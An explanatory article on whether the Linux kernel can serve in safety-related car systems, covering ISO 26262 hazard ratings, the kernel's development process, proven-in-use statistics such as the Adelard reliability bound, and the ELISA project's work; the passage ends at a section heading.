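# Linux in safety-related car systems and the ELISA project

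## How car software is shown to be safe and how the Linux kernel is written

Linux is a free, open-source operating system. Thousands of people around the world work together on its core, the kernel, which shares out a computer's processor time, memory and devices among all the other programs. Many cars already run Linux behind the centre screen, where a software failure may leave the driver without music or a map. Carmakers now want to use it for functions whose failure could injure someone. Before they sell such a car, they have to argue, with evidence, that the software is fit for the job. The car industry's standard for that argument is ISO 26262, which the people who write Linux do not follow. ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), a Linux Foundation project since 2019, works on this mismatch between the standard and how Linux is developed.

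### Hazards and the ASIL scale

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, so some reasonable risk may remain. The definition comes from ISO 26262, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) describes as the car industry's specialised version of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. It excludes harm from attackers and harm from a system that works as its designers intended, such as a camera that was never able to see through fog. Separate standards cover these two kinds of harm.

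Engineers start by defining an "item", a system that performs a function at the level of the whole vehicle, such as braking. They list the ways it could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous, then rate each combination of malfunction and situation for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly people would be hurt, rated from S0 to S3; the consultancy Kugler Maag notes that these classes refer to the abbreviated injury scale. Exposure is how common the situation is, rated from E0 to E4. Controllability is how well the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm, rated from C0 to C3, with C3 the worst case.

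A combination with a zero for any of the three factors drops out of the process. For the rest, the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* amounts to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM ("quality managed"), which means that ordinary good practice is enough. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* describes the rating as a product of the three factors, which is consistent with adding class numbers if each class represents roughly ten times the risk of the class below it. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* infers tenfold steps of this kind for exposure, where one class covers situations that take up less than 1% of operating time and the next covers 1 to 10%.

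Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?* rates a speedometer that stays blank when the driver sets off in the morning as QM, because the driver notices at once and can slow down or call a mechanic. It rates brakes that fail at high speed and leave the car uncontrollable as ASIL D. For the levels between, the notes *ASIL Introduction & ISO 26262 Overview* give the visual indicators of a parking aid (A), power windows (B) and the triggering of airbags (C) as examples. These ratings are typical, but another team could reach different ones. If engineers believe that most drivers could still stop a brakeless car with the parking brake, controllability improves by one class and the D becomes a C. According to Electronic Design, guidance from the engineering society SAE narrows the range of assumptions, but nobody can rate a hazard without making some.

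For each hazard rated A or higher, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's rating. They break the goal down into hardware and software requirements, which also inherit the rating. An ASIL is therefore primarily a rating of a hazard, and "ASIL B software" is shorthand for software developed to implement requirements with that rating. IEC 61508 has a similar scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

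### Systematic faults and the software lifecycle

Hardware wears out, and in a large batch of identical chips a few will fail each year, more or less at random. Engineers can estimate how many, so ISO 26262 includes hardware metrics based on failure probabilities. These metrics apply at ASIL B, C and D, according to EE World.

Software does not wear out. A wrong comparison in a program is present in every copy from the day of release and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Safety engineers call this a systematic fault. A second computer running the same program gives no protection, because both will fail together. The failure rate is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how often the triggering conditions occur, which varies with the car, the road and the other programs on the machine. (Developers can argue from recorded use, known as "proven in use", but only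 under strict conditions.) The standard therefore prescribes how developers must work, with more rigour at higher ASILs. This is indirect evidence of safety, based on the expectation that people who work this way will leave fewer dangerous faults behind.

A power window makes a convenient example, though nobody needs Linux to run one. The hazard is a window that closes on a child's arm, and the safety goal is that it must not. The stages that Mohan reproduces from the standard then go as follows:

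1. Engineers write the software safety requirements. One might be that the program must order the motor to stop within so many milliseconds of a jump in motor current.
2. They design the architecture: which component reads the current, which commands the motor, and what passes between them.
3. They design and code each unit. Coding rules forbid error-prone constructs, and for the language C the usual set is MISRA C.
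4. They test each unit by itself and measure how much of the code the tests reach. The demanding measure is modified condition/decision coverage. If the code stops the motor when "the window is closing and the current is high", the tests must show that either condition, on its own, can change the outcome.
5. They put the units together, test the whole, and verify it against the requirements from the first stage.

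Traces are links that let a reviewer go from any requirement to the design, the code and the test that covers it, and from any piece of code back to the reason it exists. The results go into the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

The operating system matters from the first stage. A program can respond within a set number of milliseconds only if the operating system gives it processor time soon enough and nothing else in the machine overwrites its data. These are requirements on the kernel, and they carry the same ASIL as the function that depends on them unless the engineers find another way to catch the failure.

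### Components built before the car exists

All of that assumes the developer knows which car the software is for. A company that sells operating systems to many carmakers does not, so the standard includes the safety element out of context (SEooC), a component developed for safety use before the vehicle system it will serve is known. Omnex's *ISO 26262 2018 Overview for Engineers* (2019) places the subject in Part 10, a guidance part of the standard's 2018 edition.

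The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and an ASIL, develops the component to meet them, and hands over the evidence with a list of assumptions of use, which are conditions that the supplier relies on and the buyer must make true. For example, the supplier might assume that the car has a watchdog, a separate timer circuit that resets the computer when the software stops sending signals to the timer. The buyer, or integrator, then checks all these assumptions against the real car. If the assumed requirements fall short of what the car needs, or an assumption of use does not hold, the integrator has to change the car, get the component changed or find other evidence. The integrator is also responsible for the safety of the finished system, whatever the supplier promised about the component.

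Every assumption of use moves work from the supplier to the integrator, so the list of assumptions matters as much as the safety rating. Taken to an extreme, a supplier could declare almost any software safe by assuming that something else in the car catches all its failures. According to the ELISA Project's account of a workshop in London in June 2026, participants asked how such claims hold up when the underlying hardware differs from vendor to vendor. Nicole Pappler warned that AI tools can now produce a plausible safety manual of 20 or 30 pages that may not cover the right assumptions on either side. The participants came to prefer an integration guide, an index to the information an integrator needs.

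Linux does not come with a supplier. Anyone can download the kernel, and its licence disclaims all warranty. A software company can take on the supplier's role by selling its own version with safety evidence, or the carmaker can do the supplier's work itself. ELISA does neither. In *WG & SIG Annual Update 2026*, Ahmann (2026) tells prospective users that the project cannot engineer their system to be safe or relieve them of their legal obligations.

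### How a change gets into the kernel

Developers submit a change to the kernel as a patch, a short text that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, with a message explaining why. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes the steps. The developer emails the patch to the mailing list for that part of the kernel, where anyone may object. If the patch is accepted, the maintainer of the subsystem (such as networking or memory management) adds it to a separate copy of the source. Maintainers pass their collected patches upward, seldom through more than two or three people, to Linus Torvalds. Only he can merge them into the mainline kernel, from which all other versions derive, and he cannot read every patch. In an older release, 2.6.38, he chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches himself. For the rest he relied on maintainers, who relied on the maintainers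 below them. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust.

Torvalds accepts new features for about two weeks after each release, a period known as the merge window. Over the next six to ten weeks, he accepts almost nothing but fixes, and he publishes a test version about once a week until he judges the kernel stable enough to release. He bases that judgment mainly on the list of regressions, which are things that worked before and no longer do. Kernel developers concede in the documentation that most releases go out with a handful of known regressions, because waiting would let more changes build up for the next merge window and cause more regressions.

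A small team then copies important fixes back into the released version, usually for little more than one cycle. A few versions get long-term support, if a maintainer has the need and the time. After talks with companies, the maintainers recently extended support for version 6.12 from two years to four, until December 2028, according to It's FOSS's *Your Linux LTS Kernel Will Be Supported Longer Than You Thought*. A car may well stay on the road for fifteen years. LWN reported that when support for the 5.4 series ended in December 2025, its maintainers counted 1,539 publicly listed vulnerabilities still unfixed in it and told everyone to stop using it.

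The pace of kernel development has risen sharply. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, took in 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers and at least 227 employers (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). Linux 7.3, released on 18 October, took in 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them newcomers (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*). Over a release cycle of nine or ten weeks, the 7.3 total works out to between 270 and 300 changes a day. The next version, 7.4, has already taken in 19,671 changes during its merge window, compared with 10,034 for 6.14, according to figures from the news site Phoronix quoted in *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (Slashdot, 2026).

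Phoronix attributes the growth to AI tools that find bugs and write fixes. Torvalds thinks AI may not be the whole explanation, and Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, adds that people expect 7.4 to be the next long-term version, which would give them a reason to rush to get their work in. Either way, reviewers have more work. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the patches queued there for the next release looked like low-priority fixes and cleanups from AI. He called the maintainers "completely overwhelmed", even though they also use AI models to review patches.

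### Size, configuration and memory

The kernel has about 30 million lines of code, according to the June 2026 workshop, and roughly 25 million of them are drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware. Phoronix counted 41.6 million lines in November 2026, but more than 10 million of those were comments and blank lines, leaving 31.4 million. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has nearly 6.4 million lines, according to Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*.

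No car runs all of this. Whoever builds a kernel chooses among many thousands of configuration options and leaves out the drivers and features that the machine does not need. They can also leave out the "staging" area, where developers keep drivers that do not yet meet the kernel's quality standards. This greatly reduces the code that must be shown to be safe, but two cars with the same Linux version may run quite different code, so test results from one apply only partly to the other.

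All the kernel code that remains after configuration runs in a single address space, a design engineers call monolithic. This includes drivers, file systems and the scheduler (the part that decides which program runs next). The processor stops an ordinary Linux application from writing outside its own private address space, but any thread in the kernel can in principle access any memory. A stray write in a sound driver could corrupt the data that the scheduler relies on, and the braking program would then not run when it should.

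### Why carmakers want it anyway

For decades, carmakers added a small computer whenever they added a function. According to Mohan, a modern vehicle has about 100 of these control units, which together provide some 300 functions. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) describes how manufacturers are now replacing them with a few powerful central computers that can handle data from cameras, radar and lidar and receive new software after the sale. The small, simple operating systems of the old control units are hard to adapt to these computers.

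Linux supports a wide range of hardware, largely because chipmakers write the drivers themselves. Renesas, Qualcomm, NVIDIA and NXP all sell chips to the car industry, and by Corbet's figures they contributed about 14% of the changes in version 6.19. At the London workshop, Matthew Weber and Ayan Kumar Halder described a design that uses Linux for its broad hardware support and Zephyr, a small operating system with a clearer path to certification, for control.

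Simon and colleagues add financial and staffing reasons for using Linux. Linux follows POSIX, a common set of functions that programs use to call an operating system, so carmakers can move software from one chip to another, reuse open-source components and work with standard tools. They pay no licence fee per car for the kernel itself, and many programmers already know it.

So far carmakers have mostly used Linux for QM functions. The models listed by Simon and colleagues usually run Automotive Grade Linux or Android Automotive, which also has a Linux kernel, for the screens, and a different system such as QNX or VxWorks for driver assistance and safety. Two operating systems require two sets of tools and suppliers, and the central computers make a single system attractive.

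### Where the two ways of working fail to meet

According to Ahmann, the safety standards of the various industries all call for requirements, documentation and testing, with every part of the system known, tested and managed.

| Under ISO 26262 | In the kernel project | The mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers derive requirements from a hazard in a particular vehicle. | Developers send patches because of new hardware, a bug or a wanted feature. | Kernel developers have no vehicle and no hazard in view. |
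| Architects fix components and interfaces before coding starts. | Internal interfaces change with every major release. | An architecture description goes out of date within weeks. |
| Programmers keep to restrictive coding rules, usually MISRA C. | Programmers follow the kernel's own style. | A MISRA check yields millions of findings, according to the ELISA Project. |
| Testers check each unit against its design and measure coverage. | Reviewers and testers may add a tag with their name. Corbet found review tags on 56% of patches in 6.19 and test tags on 10%. | A tag records that somebody looked. It gives no measure of coverage. |
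| Traces link each requirement to code and tests. | The version history links each change to its author and the maintainers who accepted it. | The trail leads to people and stops there. |
| The team analyses each change for its effect on safety. | Nearly 300 changes go in every day. | The integrator has to do the analysis, or stop taking changes. |
| The company releases the product once the safety case is complete. | Torvalds releases when few enough regressions remain. | Nobody checks whether a remaining fault matters to a car. |

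Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. A patch with a missing tag may still have been read, since a maintainer had to accept it. Many of the MISRA findings may be harmless, and NVIDIA has been trying AI tools to pick out the ones that carry real risk. An integrator with enough money could also write some of the missing documents afterwards, for one frozen version and one configuration.

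The missing requirements are a harder problem because so much else depends on them. A test can show that the kernel does what its programmer intended, but it counts as safety evidence only if it shows that the kernel does what the car needs. Somebody must first have written those needs down.

The kernel's shared memory greatly increases the work. Under ISO 26262, lower-rated code may coexist with higher-rated code only if the developers can show freedom from interference, meaning that no failure spreads from one to the other and violates a safety requirement. Otherwise, they must develop all of the code to the higher rating. For a Linux kernel with a single ASIL B requirement on its scheduler, that would include every driver left in the configuration, even the sound chip's.

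## The argument from wide use and measured reliability

Linux has a very long record of service. Stewart and Ahmann (2026), in *Aspects of Dependable Linux Systems*, described it in October as widely used in regulated industries for its dependability, reliability and robustness. If that record could stand in for the missing requirements and traces, carmakers would save themselves most of the work. The argument needs four premises:

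1. Linux has run for a vast number of hours.
2. If it had failed in a dangerous way during those hours, somebody would have noticed and recorded it.
3. The new use resembles the old one.
4. The software in the car is the same software that built up the record.

Few people dispute the first premise. The other three are much harder to establish, and the safety standards are strict about them.

### Proven in use under the standards

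Both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow proven-in-use claims. Under the IEC 61508 definition, quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), the developer must demonstrate that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses the element to reach its required SIL. The ISO 26262 rules are in clause 14 of Part 8. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes this route as one of the few exceptions that let a developer bypass the standard's development process. The route is open to off-the-shelf components and to components from earlier vehicles or other safety-related industries. The headings of a worked example in ISO (2012) give the order of work: defining the candidate, analysing what has changed, and comparing the record with target values.

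The targets are incident rates, measured in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours. The limits are 1 FIT for ASIL D, 10 FIT for ASIL C and 100 FIT for ASIL B, according to the same 2018 paper, though the ASIL B figure may be looser than the standard's own.

A developer also needs enough failure-free hours to support the claimed failure rate. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). That chance is 5% when λT is about 3, so T hours without failure support a rate below about 3/T with 95% confidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for IEC 61508. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 3 million failure-free hours, and a rate below 10⁻⁸ takes 300 million. By the same arithmetic, ASIL D's 1 FIT takes 3 billion hours, or 1.2 billion at 70% confidence.

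Conventions differ on how many hours of operation to require. SIL 2 covers failure rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* aims for 10⁻⁷, which raises the requirement from 3 million hours to 30 million. The railway standard EN 50129 is far more lenient, recommending a million hours of operation and two years of experience for SIL 3 and 4. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) points out that the standard doesn't explain these figures. A million failure-free hours supports a rate no better than 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band.

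The fourth premise is the strictest condition. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reports that the binary (the compiled program) and the processor chip must be identical to those in the recorded history, and that IEC 61508 requires about a year or more of recorded use. Hardly any of the world's hours of Linux use meet this condition, because versions, build options and chips differ so much. For a new car, the only usable history is that of its own build on its own chip, which is close to nothing.

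### The 2002 study for the British safety regulator

The first serious attempt to judge Linux on its record predates ISO 26262. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, commissioned it together with the Ministry of Defence and the Civil Aviation Authority. Pierce (2002), in *Preliminary assessment of Linux for safety related systems*, examined version 2.4 of the kernel as an ordinary distribution supplied it. He proposed three criteria for any operating system:

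- Its behaviour must be known exactly enough that the application's designer does not rely on a mistaken belief about it.
- Its behaviour must suit the application.
- It must be reliable enough for the application to meet its safety integrity requirement, taking the rest of the system into account.

Linux did only moderately well on the first criterion. Pierce found manual pages, textbooks and the POSIX standard, and anyone could read the source code as a last resort. But he found no single definition of how Linux behaves, and little about how it behaves under overload or at the limits of its capacity. On the second criterion, he judged it suitable for applications without very tight deadlines. Timers on a PC had a resolution of 10 milliseconds, and the scheduler ensured that every program got some processor time but did not guarantee when.

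For the third criterion he looked for evidence from the field, but most of what he found was anecdotal. A conservative estimate put 7 or 8 million Linux systems in service. About 125,000 of them were registered with a project that collected usage statistics, and their average uptime was 35 days. That figure is a poor guide to reliability because uptime also ends when an owner shuts a machine down for an upgrade. One internet provider had seen no failures in a Linux server over ten months, while a Windows NT server with the same workload failed every six weeks on average. But ten failure-free months on one machine are only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 2,400 hours.

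Pierce's employer, the consultancy CSE International, put the mean time between failures at more than 30,000 hours and possibly close to 50,000. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires at least 100,000 hours. The best direct figure in the study therefore fell short of even SIL 1, though Pierce still called the field evidence encouraging.

Despite that figure, he considered Linux broadly acceptable for SIL 1 and SIL 2, provided that the hardware was good enough, Linux suited the application, and the designers had analysed the effects of an operating system failure and taken precautions. For SIL 3, he proposed a certification project to write a specification, build tests that trace to it, and inspect the code. He thought this would take six to eight person-years, or 18 months to two years for a team of four or five. He considered SIL 4 out of reach because nobody could reasonably produce the evidence.

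He was less sure about SIL 3 than the published summaries suggest. In the executive summary he wrote that certification "might be possible", but the abstract and HSE's web page on the study, *Preliminary assessment of Linux for safety related systems*, both have "would be possible". The project seems never to have happened. Sherwood (2024), in *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, a review posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, found no sign of it.

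### The Adelard bound

To support SIL 2, Pierce needed a much better number than CSE's 50,000 hours. He got it from a formula by two researchers at Adelard, a safety consultancy. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, had shown that after t hours of use the average failure rate of a program is at most N/(e·t). Here N is the number of faults it started with and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The derivation, which they repeat in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), is short:

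1. Take a fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it stays hidden for t hours, and is therefore still in the program, is e^(−λt).
2. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λ·e^(−λt).
3. For a given t, this contribution is largest when λ = 1/t. A fault that strikes more often has probably shown itself and been fixed, and one that strikes less often does little harm. The largest value is 1/(e·t).
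4. N faults together can contribute at most N times as much.

The formula is appealing because it needs only an estimate of the number of faults and a count of hours. Nobody has to know how often each hidden fault causes a failure.

To estimate N, Pierce counted about 60 fixes to the core of the 2.4 kernel, leaving out new and unusual drivers, and rounded up to 100. He assumed that all these faults had been present in the previous version, 2.2, and that 20,000 people had used it on PCs for a year. If the machines ran day and night, t is 20,000 × 8,760, or 175.2 million hours. Multiplying by e gives 476 million, and 100 divided by 476 million is 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or one failure in 4.8 million hours, which is within the SIL 2 band. Pierce reported only that the figure was well above a million hours.

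This is roughly a hundred times better than CSE's experience. The two figures are consistent because CSE's was a lower limit, but nobody had observed anything close to 4.8 million hours between failures.

In the units of ISO 26262, the result is 210 FIT, which is 21 times the limit for ASIL C and 210 times the limit for ASIL D. It also exceeds the 100 FIT limit for ASIL B, which may be generous. The formula would not count as a proven-in-use argument anyway, because such an argument compares recorded incidents with a limit, and Bishop and Bloomfield's bound does not use observed failures.

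The bound also depends on several assumptions. Fixing one fault must not affect the others. The pattern of use must stay the same, so that each fault's failure rate stays constant. No two faults may be triggered by the same inputs, so that their rates add up. Users must detect every failure, and developers must fix the fault behind it immediately. Bishop and Bloomfield relax the last assumption. If a fault causes d failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes N·d/(e·t).

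The result changes considerably with the inputs:

| Inputs | Bound per hour | FIT | IEC 61508 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce's figures, machines always on | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 210 | SIL 2 |
| The same, machines on for 2,000 hours a year | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 920 | SIL 2, just |
| The same as the first row, with five failures before each fix | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,050 | SIL 1 |
| The same as the first row, with 1,539 faults | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,230 | SIL 1 |
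| 100 faults, 7 million machines always on | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 | Better than SIL 4 requires |

The figure of 1,539 is the number of known vulnerabilities left in the 5.4 kernel when its support ended. Many of them would never cause a failure in a car, so the row only shows how much depends on the guess for N. A count of fixes is a weak basis for that guess because it leaves out errors nobody has found. In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, Chou, Yang and colleagues instead ran automatic checks over the whole kernel source, though these catch fewer kinds of error than a human reader would.

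The last row uses the lower estimate of how many Linux machines existed in 2002. With those hours, the formula would rate an unmodified desktop kernel as good enough for brakes. Nobody believes that, and Pierce did not suggest it. An hour of use belongs in t only if a failure during that hour would have led to a fix, but most people whose computer freezes just restart it.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

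Ladkin and Littlewood make the second premise an explicit condition for any statistical claim from service history. The record must contain every failure and no false alarms. The Linux kernel helps with this by emitting an "oops", a summary of what it was doing, when it detects an internal failure. Guo, Senna Tschudin and colleagues (2013) studied these reports in *Oops! What about a Million Kernel Oopses?* as a guide to which bugs developers should fix first.

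However, an oops covers only failures that the kernel can detect. If the scheduler lets a program run 50 milliseconds late, the kernel may not detect a fault, and a desktop user would not notice. The same delay could be dangerous in a program that controls brakes. Billions of hours of use on desktops and servers could include many such delays without any being reported.

Reports by people also have gaps. In a guidance document, the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) urges caution with operating history because manual reporting has weaknesses. In *Survival of CVEs in the Linux kernel* (The Shape of Code, 2024), Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, calls public fault logs a very messy source. He adds that people who claim suitably low failure probabilities for software publish neither their calculations nor their data.

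### Whether the use and the software are the same

Ladkin and Littlewood reject a common argument for running a safety function at SIL 3 on a real-time operating system. In the case they describe, the client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, several times what the tables require. The mathematics treats this record as a series of runs whose inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution. For an operating system, one run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that reached the machine in between, including the timing. Almost no such sequence occurs twice. The figures hold only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to show that.

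They insist that "the same" means identical, and give an example. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records leave that mode out because it is not part of normal operation. If the new application occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though the two patterns of use differ in only one way. In another case they cite, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation, but the program soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

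Taken literally, this condition would rule out the service history of every operating system, including those that already have safety certificates. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) takes a less strict approach. It assumes that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often the faulty code runs, and corrects the reliability bound for the change in use. In one example, a program has a common section and two branches of equal length. During testing, 99% of runs take the first branch, but in service the runs split evenly. The second branch therefore runs fifty times as often as before, and the bound for the whole program becomes about 17 times worse. The bound would not have worsened if the test runs had also been split evenly. A factor of 17 would lower Pierce's estimate for Linux from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

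So past use is more convincing when it has exercised the code evenly, and Linux's use has been very uneven. Nearly every machine runs the basic scheduler and memory code, while some drivers and error-handling routines run on few machines or almost never. Pierce similarly noted that even mature operating systems failed in tests of rarely used features, and that most field experience came from PCs.

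Linux also keeps changing. In a mailing-list discussion, *What do we know about software reliability?*, Bishop stressed that his theory predicts a future failure rate on the assumption that people fix faults along the way. In the mainline kernel, the fixes arrive together with thousands of other changes, and newly written code starts with no hours of use. Even predictions of a much simpler property, the kernel's size, become less accurate on later versions. The Shape of Code's *Predicting the size of the Linux kernel binary* describes a model that learned to predict kernel size from build options. Its average error was 5% on version 4.13, which it was trained on, but 20% on 4.15 and 32% on 5.7.

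Long-term support versions fit the theory better because their maintainers mostly add fixes. A carmaker that wants to use service history would do best to start with one and keep to a single configuration.

### How long very low failure rates take to show

Even a perfect record of identical use can support only limited claims about reliability. Littlewood and the computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini derived a formula, given by Bishop and Bloomfield, for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate: after T hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). After a year without failure, the chance of another such year is only one half. Reducing the chance of failure in the next hour to one in a billion requires about a billion failure-free hours, or 114,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached much the same figure by extrapolating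 how reliability grows as testers find and fix faults.

The Adelard bound is even more demanding for software with many faults. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it requires N/e billion hours, where N is the number of faults, or about 37 billion hours for 100 faults. The formula is much less demanding if the program probably has no relevant fault, which is realistic for a small program but hardly for one with millions of lines. Bishop and Bloomfield later published a less pessimistic version of the bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

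Carmakers do have the advantage of selling many cars. A million cars driven for an hour a day produce 365 million hours a year. If nothing failed and nobody changed the software, those hours could support the ASIL C rate at 95% confidence in about ten months and the ASIL D rate in a little over eight years. Eight years is twice as long as the maintainers have promised to support even the 6.12 kernel. Somebody also has to approve the first car before it has any record, so the hours would have to come from a function with no safety role, which may use the kernel differently from a safety function.

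### Counting the paths through the kernel

Nicholas Mc Guire, Imanol Allende and their colleagues have tried a different statistical approach, based on what the kernel does while a program runs. For *Inherent Diversity in Replicated Architectures* (2015), Okech, Mc Guire and Okelo-Odongo repeatedly ran a fragment of a simple program and compared the paths it took through kernel code. The paths varied even though nothing had gone wrong, so the program's input alone does not determine what the kernel executes. They suggest this variation could be useful, because if the kernels on two computers take different paths, a fault that both contain may affect only one of them. They planned to test the idea by deliberately inserting faults.

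This variation is a problem for testing because a test that passes once has checked only one path, and the next run may take another. Sherwood cites 2023 work by Chen and colleagues, which found that system load and the choice of file system both affect how much the paths vary. This further weakens the third premise, because a kernel on a busy car computer may take paths that it rarely took on a quiet server.

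Allende uses statistical path coverage to estimate how much the tests have missed. One of his tools is the Good-Turing method, which biologists also use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Many paths that turn up only once suggest that many others have not turned up yet. If testers record 10,000 runs and five paths turn up exactly once, the chance that the next run takes a new path is about 5 in 10,000.

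Allende and colleagues applied such methods in 2021 to an automatic emergency braking system on Linux and obtained a probability of 1.42 × 10⁻⁴. Sherwood calls this the probability of a software-related failure, but the conclusions he quotes from their paper refer to the probability of executing untested paths, most of which presumably work. If the figure applies to each run, a program that runs ten times a second would take an untested path about five times an hour. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how likely an untested path is to contain a fault and how much harm the fault would do. Mc Guire (2016), in *Discussion of Statistical Methods for SIL2LinuxMP*, had sketched similar steps for an industry project that sought SIL 2 certification for Linux. The steps were to estimate the bugs, then the application's exposure to them, and then their severity.

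Allende and colleagues also noted that the standards give no reference value for judging such a probability. Sherwood, whose company Codethink is preparing to discuss Linux with certification authorities, considers this a fundamental flaw. He thinks the standards set failure probabilities only for hardware because they wrongly treat software as deterministic. Ladkin and Littlewood, however, argue that under IEC 61508 software inherits a required failure rate from the SIL of the function it serves, even though the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate it. On their reading, that rate is the reference value, and the difficulty is producing evidence that the software meets it.

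The data behind the method also drew criticism. In the discussion *State of the art for "safe Linux"*, Jones (2024) called Allende's thesis interesting research on path coverage that happened to use Linux, and pointed out that the program it traced was 28 lines long. He thinks some of its assumptions do not fit the available data on software reliability, and he asked how the variation in Linux compares with that in other operating systems. He also dismissed the whole field as little better than opinion. Ladkin (2024) replied that the field's main conference had published 1,116 papers in its first thirty meetings. This shows that the field is active, but it does not supply the missing failure data for Linux.

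Allende, who now works at Codethink, and Mc Guire are due to give a talk called "GNU/Linux Failure Rate Quantification" at Open Source Summit Japan on 7 December 2026, according to the ELISA Project's *Exploring Linux, Zephyr, and Xen in Safety-Critical Systems*.

### What usage data can support

Few people in ELISA now argue that wide use alone shows Linux is safe. At the London workshop in June 2026, Paul Albertella of Codethink, Igor Stoppa of NVIDIA and Pete Brink of the certification company UL Solutions led a session on how to enable Linux in safety applications. They said that wide use is not enough to establish a safety argument, and that engineers have to assess safety within a specific system. The ELISA Project wrote afterwards that its community had become more comfortable saying openly that "proven in use" is not a real safety claim for Linux.

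Usage data are still useful for narrower claims, especially when engineers collect them on purpose. At the workshop, Jan Altenberg described how OSADL, an association of companies that use open-source software in industry, runs a collection of test computers continuously and reads their health data every five minutes. Modern processors have caches, parallel execution and automatic slowdowns when they get hot, so nobody can work out the longest possible delay from the code alone. Long measurements show how late the kernel runs a program on a given machine, including delays that ordinary users would miss, but they cannot rule out a longer delay in the future.

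Operating records can also support a claim of modest reliability, which may be all that a well-designed system needs from Linux. If separate hardware brings the car to a safe state whenever Linux stops working, the carmaker might accept one such failure in 50,000 hours, a limit set mainly to avoid stranding customers. Seventeen computers running the car's own software under a realistic load for a year without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence.

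## The argument that Linux's own development process is good enough

ISO 26262 assessors judge software mainly by its development process, so an argument about how Linux is developed is more familiar to them than one about how many people use it.

Safety standards prescribe practices to meet objectives, such as catching faults before release or controlling which changes get into a product. Kernel developers pursue the same objectives in other ways, through public review, maintainers who answer for their part of the code, continuous testing and fast repair. The argument is that if the objectives are what matter, an assessor should accept the kernel's process as equivalent to one that follows the standard.

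Mc Guire, the safety coordinator of the Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL), made an early version of this argument in *Linux for Safety Critical Systems in IEC 61508 Context* (2007). He suggested documenting how the kernel is developed and arguing that the result is at least as good as compliant software. As evidence, he pointed to the merge window, the test releases, a public suite of about 3,000 tests, and checks inside the kernel that had exposed many bugs before they caused problems in the field. He thought a loose group of developers could only manage a project of this size by following very strict rules. He also wrote that the main issue was whether safety assessors would accept this kind of argument.

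Mc Guire later studied linux-next, a copy of the source where patches meant for the next merge window are brought together early. He found that in 2016 it combined the work from 232 separate copies about five times a week, so conflicts surfaced before the patches reached Torvalds. Automated services then compiled the result and tried to start it. A safety engineer would recognise this as integration testing. Every maintainer who joins gets a message saying that patches must have been posted to the mailing list and that the maintainer must have reviewed and successfully tested them. This message is the only check on the maintainer's own tests that Mc Guire mentions.

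In *Collaborate on Linux for Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (2018), Lukas Bulwahn, then a safety expert at BMW Car IT, argued that the Linux community had been improving its process for more than 25 years, fixing technical and procedural problems once they became pressing. He said the evidence already exists in public archives and can indicate that "selected parts and properties" of Linux meet all the objectives of SIL 2.

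The argument relies on the community's development process, so a company that makes its own safety version of the kernel and stops following the mainline can no longer claim the benefits of that process. Bulwahn, McGuire and Stewart (2018), in *Past and Future*, gave this as the reason an industry collaboration could not produce a separate kernel for safety.

### The provisions for software that already exists

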